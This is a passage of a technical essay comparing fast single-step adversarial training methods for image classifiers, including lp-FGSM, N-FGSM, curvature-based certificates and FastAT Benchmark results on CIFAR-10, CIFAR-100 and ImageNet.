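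Kinks cause a different problem. In the one-dimensional example with the kink at 0.4, the exact second derivative at x = 0 is positive, so a rule that used it would take the full step and reach a loss of only 0.06. Comparing the gradients at the two ends of the step does better, because the gradient at the far end reflects the change in slope at the kink. The ratio is −0.48, and the rule stops at 0.68, where the loss is 0.20. This is still past the kink, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.51, because a parabola spreads the change in slope over the whole step.

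The plots of collapsed networks suggest a worse case, in which the loss rises, falls and then flattens. The slope at the far end is close to zero, so the ratio is also close to zero, and the exact formula would place the peak at the end of the step. SORA's fixed numerator helps here because a ratio of zero gives α* = 0.02, or about 5/255, which brings the average step back to where the bump is likely to be.

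### A penalty that makes the inner problem concave

A limit on the largest eigenvalue of H covers every direction at once. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use one to make the inner problem solvable. They replace the perturbation ball with a charge for distance, which for the squared ℓ2 distance gives

max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂².

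The matrix of second derivatives is now H − γI. If the input gradient changes by at most L‖δ − δ′‖ between any two points δ and δ′, no eigenvalue of H exceeds L, so a penalty γ greater than L makes the expression strongly concave, whether the loss itself curves upwards or downwards. The expression then has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

The solution δ̂ of the penalised problem is also the worst perturbation in the ball of radius ‖δ̂‖. No perturbation in this ball has a larger penalty than δ̂, so if one had a higher loss, δ̂ would not be the solution.

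The fixed-point theorem of Mehouachi and Jabari does not cover the convex loss 0.1t + t², which has L = 2. With γ = 2.1, the penalised loss is 0.1t − 0.05t², which peaks at t = 1, where the original loss is also largest on the interval from −1 to 1. But the solution is sensitive to γ, moving to 0.5 for γ = 2.2 and to 0.1 for γ = 3. In general, ‖δ̂‖ equals ‖∇ℓ(x + δ̂)‖/γ, so the radius differs between images. Requiring γ > L therefore rules out large radii when the curvature is high and the slope is low.

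The method needs a smooth network, because no finite L exists for a ReLU network. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard. They recommend sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). An ELU replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve.

Sinha and colleagues also bound the average loss when an attacker may shift the whole data distribution at an average transport cost of at most ρ. Under any such attack, the average loss is at most γρ plus the average value of the penalised problem, plus a statistical error. They concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

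On MNIST, a convolutional ELU network trained with 15 ascent steps per image kept at least 99% clean accuracy and resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. The penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network did worse than other methods against large perturbations, as one might expect, since small values of γ no longer guarantee concavity. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, so concavity provides a guarantee but does not make training faster.

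### Certificates from curvature bounds

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use limits on both sides. Let f be the margin between the correct class's logit and another class's, and suppose that every eigenvalue of its input Hessian lies between m < 0 and M > 0 everywhere. To find the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ρ that lowers the margin most, they solve

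min over δ of f(x + δ) + (η/2)(‖δ‖² − ρ²).

For η ≥ −m, the added term cancels the worst downward curvature of f, so the problem is convex. This is the same idea as the distance penalty, with the signs reversed because the attacker now minimises. Each such η gives a lower bound on the margin in the ball. If the solution for the best η has length exactly ρ, it is the worst perturbation.

A similar problem gives a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can make the other class win:

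min over δ of ½‖δ‖² + η f(x + δ).

The Lagrangian is convex for η between −1/M and −1/m. The best η gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and this bound is exact if the solution lies on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' distance formula uses a similar idea but treats the quadratic approximation as exact. Here, m and M bound the curvature everywhere, so the lower bound on distance is proven.

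Singla and Feizi compute these limits from the weights. For deep networks, the limit scales with the product of the weight matrices' norms and with the largest second derivative of the activation function. The activation function must therefore have bounded first and second derivatives, as sigmoid, tanh and softplus do. ReLU does not qualify, though Singla and Feizi devised a workaround for two-layer ReLU networks.

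The product of norms quickly becomes too pessimistic as depth grows, so they also penalise the limit during training. On MNIST, the share of images with an ℓ2 certificate above 0.5 changed as follows for fully connected sigmoid networks:

| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.2% | 83.5% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
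| 4 | 0.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |

In a separate test with stronger penalties, the attack found the provably worst perturbation of length 0.5 for every image. Without penalties, it did so for 5% of images on a two-layer network and for none on deeper networks. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points with two layers and by 3 points with four.

At the larger radius of 1.58, with softplus activations, Singla and Feizi certified 69.8% of images for a two-layer network and 53.2% for a four-layer network. Competing methods that propagate bounds through the network reached at most 45%. These percentages are from samples of 150 correctly classified images, and by default the certificate covers only the runner-up class, so the boundary with a third class could be closer. The networks are also small, and Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform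 poorly on it. Their limit on curvature is likely to be loose for very deep networks.

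## Whether the choice of model changes the robustness obtained

With only one gradient per image, the linear and convex models of the loss lead to the same perturbation, as Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge in a footnote. The choice of model therefore cannot explain why their single-step method, ℓp-FGSM, stays robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where plain FGSM training collapses.

The choice of norm is the most obvious thing that might affect robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari started by observing that single-step training collapses with ℓ∞ perturbations but not with ℓ2 ones. They compared an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, this makes the FGSM step about 14 times as long as the ℓ2 step, so either the shape of the perturbation or its length could explain the difference. Their later results have the same problem.

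### How ℓp-FGSM chooses the norm

For p between 2 and infinity, the ℓp step is a compromise between the gradient and its sign. Mehouachi and Jabari first tried fixed values of p at 8/255. Training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but reached only 20–40% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while training with p of 32 or more did better at first and then collapsed. The best value differed between data sets, so they chose p separately for each image, according to how concentrated its gradient is.

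They measure concentration with the participation ratio,

PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

It is 1 if only one coordinate of the gradient is non-zero and d if all coordinates have the same magnitude, so it roughly counts the coordinates that matter. (Physicists use a similar ratio to describe how widely an electron is spread out.) It also determines the angle θ between the ℓ2 step, which follows g, and the FGSM step, which follows sign(g):

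cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d) = √(PR/d).

The more concentrated the gradient, the wider the angle between it and the ℓ∞ step, which moves every coordinate by the full ε even where there is hardly any slope. Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that training collapses when concentrated gradients are combined with this step. In their runs, the participation ratio, which is low when the gradient is concentrated, fell sharply as the collapse began. That fits the hypothesis, but the collapse changes the gradient in many ways at once, so the fall could equally be an effect of the collapse.

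The adaptive rule reduces θ by a chosen fraction β. With τ = cos((1 − β)θ), it sets

q = 1 + (τ/cos θ − 1) / ΔH and p = q/(q − 1).

The entropy gap ΔH measures how unequal the coordinates are. If ρ_i = |g_i|/‖g‖₁, then ΔH = Σ (ρ_i − 1/d) log ρ_i. The rule comes from a first-order expansion around q = 1, so it is accurate only for small changes in q. Setting β = 0 gives FGSM, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend β from 0.01 to 0.1.

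For example, let g = (3, 1, 1, 1). The participation ratio is 36/12 = 3, and θ is 30 degrees. With β = 0.1 the target is 27 degrees. The entropy gap is 0.275, which gives q = 1.105 and p = 10.5. The step is ε · (0.94, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84), whereas the FGSM step is ε · (1, 1, 1, 1). The angle drops to 27.1 degrees, as intended, but the step is also 13% shorter.

### Why convexity cannot explain the gain

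No coordinate of that step reaches ε. With finite p, the step always ends strictly inside the ℓ∞ box unless the gradient has only one non-zero coordinate, but a convex loss has a maximum at a corner of the box. A convex loss also never falls along a step that starts uphill, so dividing the example step by 0.94, which brings its first coordinate up to ε, would give a loss at least as high. If the loss were linear, the ℓp step would increase it by 5.34ε and the FGSM step by 6ε.

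The ℓp step maximizes a linear loss only within the ℓp ball, which is smaller than the box that the attacker may use at test time. The success of ℓp-FGSM therefore doesn't support convexity, and it counts against convexity if stopping short of the boundary really does find higher losses.

PGD training was just as robust when Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every perturbation to a corner, so avoiding the corners is not an advantage in itself. They concluded that the difference between PGD and FGSM is that PGD uses several gradients to find a good corner.

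### Smaller perturbations as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that ℓp-FGSM works because its steps are shorter. Mehouachi and Jabari give the maximum Euclidean length of an ℓp step as ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is d^(−1/p) times the length of an FGSM step. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the table gives the radius at which an FGSM step would have that maximum length.

| p | Equivalent FGSM radius, at most |
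|---|---|
| 64 | 7.1/255 |
| 32 | 6.2/255 |
| 16 | 4.8/255 |
| 4 | 1.1/255 |

Mehouachi and Jabari found that CIFAR-10 training avoids collapse for p up to somewhere between 16 and 32. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that plain FGSM training works up to a radius of 6/255. So the longest ℓp steps that avoid collapse are about as long as the longest FGSM steps that do. The two groups used different networks, so some of this agreement may be coincidence, but it suggests that step length accounts for much of the effect. Step length also explains the poor robustness at p = 4, where the perturbations are tiny.

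Length explains the SVHN results less well. SVHN tolerated higher values of p than CIFAR-10. If only length mattered, it should need lower values, because random-start FGSM collapses at a smaller radius on SVHN.

Perturbation length cannot fully explain the robustness of other methods either. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduced N-FGSM, whose perturbations are longer than those of FGSM. They found that the gradient step must not be too long compared with the noise. With noise drawn from the ε-box and no clipping, a gradient step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while 1.5ε gave zero. Lengthening the step without adding noise also gave zero. The noise must therefore be part of the explanation for N-FGSM. The basic form of ℓp-FGSM has no noise, so a shorter step may still be what protects it.

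One could settle this by training with plain FGSM and shrinking each step to the length of the ℓp step for the same image. If this worked as well as the ℓp step, the participation ratio would just be a way of choosing a step length. Mehouachi and Jabari compare their method only with full-length FGSM steps.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari trained a 28-layer wide residual network with β = 0.01 and averaged the results over three seeds. Their main CIFAR experiments lasted 30 epochs. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

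| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% / 0.0% | 74.6% / 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 80.1% / 35.8% | 69.2% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.7% / 41.7% | 52.9% / 22.5% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 79.8% / 42.4% | 58.4% / 25.9% |

The lead over N-FGSM in robust accuracy is 0.8 points at 8/255, about as large as the spread between seeds. At 16/255 it is 3.4 points, much larger than the spread. Clean accuracy is about 5 points higher at both radii.

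Their PGD results look much better for ℓp-FGSM. At 16/255, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 37.2%, compared with 25.1% for N-FGSM, and this lead shrinks by almost three quarters under AutoAttack. The PGD lead therefore probably overstates the advantage of ℓp-FGSM, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures seem to come from different training runs. For instance, random-start FGSM at 8/255 has 0% accuracy under PGD and 35.8% under the stronger AutoAttack, which would be impossible for the same networks.

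For ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pre-trained 50-layer network for 15 epochs with β = 0.1. At 6/255, ℓp-FGSM gave 19.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM, 16.5% for random-start FGSM and 0.1% for plain FGSM. At 2/255, it was no better than FGSM (37.9% against 38.2%).

The figures for the other methods come from de Jorge and colleagues, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of the 2.7-point lead. The zero for plain FGSM is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% with it at the same radius, slightly more than ℓp-FGSM achieved. Whether FGSM training collapses at this radius evidently depends on the run or on details of the set-up.

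### The FastAT Benchmark

A fair comparison needs the same network and training schedule for every method. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, which reimplements over twenty fast methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method trains an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, data augmentation and label smoothing, and without extra data. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, test it with AutoAttack, and repeat everything with three seeds.

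Mehouachi and Jabari added ℓp-FGSM to the original benchmark by changing only the attack step in the benchmark's FGSM code. They chose β = 0.04 on CIFAR-10 validation images and kept it for CIFAR-100. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 with the standard deviation across seeds, and the training time on CIFAR-10 relative to FGSM.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Time |
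|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 1.00 |
| ℓp-FGSM | 82.2% | 46.8 ± 0.1% | 24.3 ± 0.6% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 2.81 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 1.47 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 14.4 ± 3.3% | 1.47 |
| ℓp-FGSM, noise and consistency | 78.2% | 49.6 ± 0.2% | 26.4 ± 0.1% | 1.42 |
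| FGSM, noise and consistency | 71.1% | 46.0 ± 5.9% | – | 1.40 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 3.48 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 3.52 |

NuAT penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the difference between a batch's clean and adversarial logits.

Weight averaging raises the score for plain FGSM because, as Pan points out, the averaged weights stay robust for longer than the current ones. The score therefore does not show that the current weights stayed robust. Weight averaging also explains why ordinary PGD training does worse than many single-step methods. The last row of the table is the fair multi-step reference, and no single-step method beats it.

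ELLE's spread is as large as it would be if two runs had reached about 47% and the third only 3%. The mean is therefore a poor measure of how robust a successful run is, and mostly reflects how often the method fails at the benchmark's settings.

Replacing the FGSM step with the ℓp step raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points and adds almost no training time, but N-FGSM is slightly faster and its robust accuracy is a point higher. In Mehouachi and Jabari's own CIFAR-10 experiments, ℓp-FGSM was more robust than N-FGSM. The reversal is larger on CIFAR-100, where under 50-step PGD they measured 32.4% for ℓp-FGSM, 26.7% for N-FGSM and 27.0% for GradAlign. The benchmark figures are 29.9%, 30.4% and 30.9% respectively. The benchmark's smaller β may have put ℓp-FGSM at a disadvantage on CIFAR-100, where Mehouachi and Jabari used 0.1.

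### Replacing the ℓp step with FGSM

The two rows with noise and consistency give the most informative comparison. Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that the strongest single-step methods in the benchmark share two ingredients, so they added both to ℓp-FGSM. The attack starts from a randomly perturbed image, and a penalty discourages differences between the logits at the start and end of the step. Together, these changes raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100.

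A control run used the same recipe on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary FGSM step. With one of the three seeds, training collapsed at epoch 37, when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16%. The best checkpoint from before the collapse reached 39.2% under AutoAttack. With the other two seeds, robust accuracy was 49.3%, nearly the same as the 49.6% for the ℓp step.

When training does not collapse, the choice of step hardly affects robustness. The ℓp step gives about 3 points more clean accuracy, as expected from a shorter perturbation. It may also make training more stable, but the evidence is weak because only one of the six runs collapsed. If both steps were equally prone to collapse, a single failure would still occur with FGSM half the time.

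On CIFAR-100, ℓp-FGSM without the extra ingredients collapsed late in training. The benchmark score doesn't reflect this because the selected checkpoint was saved before the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for this data set. In a separate experiment, they trained a wider network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without collapse, and they present this as evidence of long-term stability. That stability evidently depends on the set-up and on β, even though the method adapts p to each image.

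### What the scores show about the models of the loss

GradAlign and ELLE enforce local linearity, Mehouachi and Jabari motivate ℓp-FGSM by convexity, and N-FGSM has no curvature term. Robust accuracy differs by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100 among N-FGSM, GradAlign and ℓp-FGSM, which suggests that the choice of model has little effect on robustness.

Changes unrelated to the model of the loss matter more. Averaging the weights improves PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. Pan used the same benchmark to test a method that combines two penalties on logit differences, one of them NuAT's. On CIFAR-100, lowering the weight of the NuAT penalty from 4.0 to 1.0 raised robust accuracy from 11.2% to 26.1%. Further tuning raised it to 27.2%, slightly more than PGD with averaged weights, in about half the time. On CIFAR-10, where Pan also resets the weights after a drop in robustness,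 the method reached 50.5%. The method still attacks with a single signed gradient step from a random start.

These results leave open whether the model of the loss matters. Every single-step method in the table builds its attack from one gradient, so the scores can't separate the effects of linearity and convexity. The methods also differ in their noise, clipping, step length and penalties. SORA, in which Teymourian and colleagues combine a curvature estimate with random step lengths, differs in these respects too. De Jorge and colleagues plotted N-FGSM's loss surface at the end of training and found it about as smooth as GradAlign's, so strong noise may produce some of the linearity that GradAlign enforces.

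### The missing experiment

A proper test would let each attack use at least two gradients and vary only what the attack does with the second. The noise, clipping, penalties, network and training schedule would be the same for all. Suppose the first gradient comes from the image and the second from the corner that FGSM picks. Each model of the loss then suggests a different rule:

- Under linearity, the second gradient contains nothing new, so the attack stays at the FGSM corner.
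- Under convexity, moving to the corner given by the signs of the second gradient can never lower the loss, so the attack moves there.
- If the curvature can have either sign, the attack compares the slopes at the two ends of the step. If the slope at the far end is negative, it moves back to the estimated peak.

Two small examples show how much the choice can matter. The first is the one-dimensional loss with a kink at 0.5, on which FGSM overshoots. The second is a convex loss over the box with ε = 1, g = (1, 0.1) and H = [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.3]]. The table gives the rise in loss under each rule.

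| Rule | Loss with a kink | Convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| Convex | −0.12 | 2.05 |
| Curvature of either sign | 0.57 | 1.25 |

On the convex loss, the second gradient is (1.5, −0.1), so the convex rule flips the second coordinate and reaches a better corner. The slope along the step is still positive there, so the curvature rule does not move. On the loss with the kink, the convex rule jumps to the far end of the interval, where the loss is lowest.

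Before training anything, one could run the three rules on saved checkpoints of the same networks and compare the losses they reach with those of a much stronger attack. This would show which model describes the loss best, without the feedback between attack and weights that occurs during training. Training runs would then show whether a better attack gives a more robust network. These runs would need many seeds, because if the true collapse rate were 10%, it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

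Mehouachi and Jabari list multi-step training with their fixed-point method as future work. The closest existing experiment is by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Their attack repeats

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)),

where γ starts at 1 and shrinks with each step. The first step is FGSM, and keeping γ at 1 would give the full steps that convexity justifies. They report that training with this attack gives robustness similar to PGD training, but they did not compare it with the full-step version.

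Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found a way to tell how much the later gradients matter. The attack is a weighted average of sign vectors, so its Euclidean length shrinks when signs change between steps. If two steps have equal weight and a fraction s of the signs flips between them, the length is √(1 − s) times the maximum. On CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with PGD, 20-step attacks at 8/255 had nearly the maximum length, so few signs had changed. During FGSM training, the length dropped at the same time as robust accuracy. The drop was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time.

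Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used this to decide how many gradients to compute. Their adaptive method measures the length on the first few batches of each epoch. If it is below a threshold, the attack gets two more steps for the rest of the epoch. Otherwise, the number of steps is halved. They report training times close to those of single-step methods, with only a small loss of robustness compared with PGD.

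These measurements suggest that the missing experiment would find little difference between the rules in a healthy network. There, the second gradient has almost the same signs as the first, so the linear and convex rules would pick nearly the same corner. The slope at that corner would still be positive for most images, so the curvature rule would stay there too. The rules would differ mainly when training is close to collapse, so the choice of model probably affects how often training fails more than how robust a successful run becomes.
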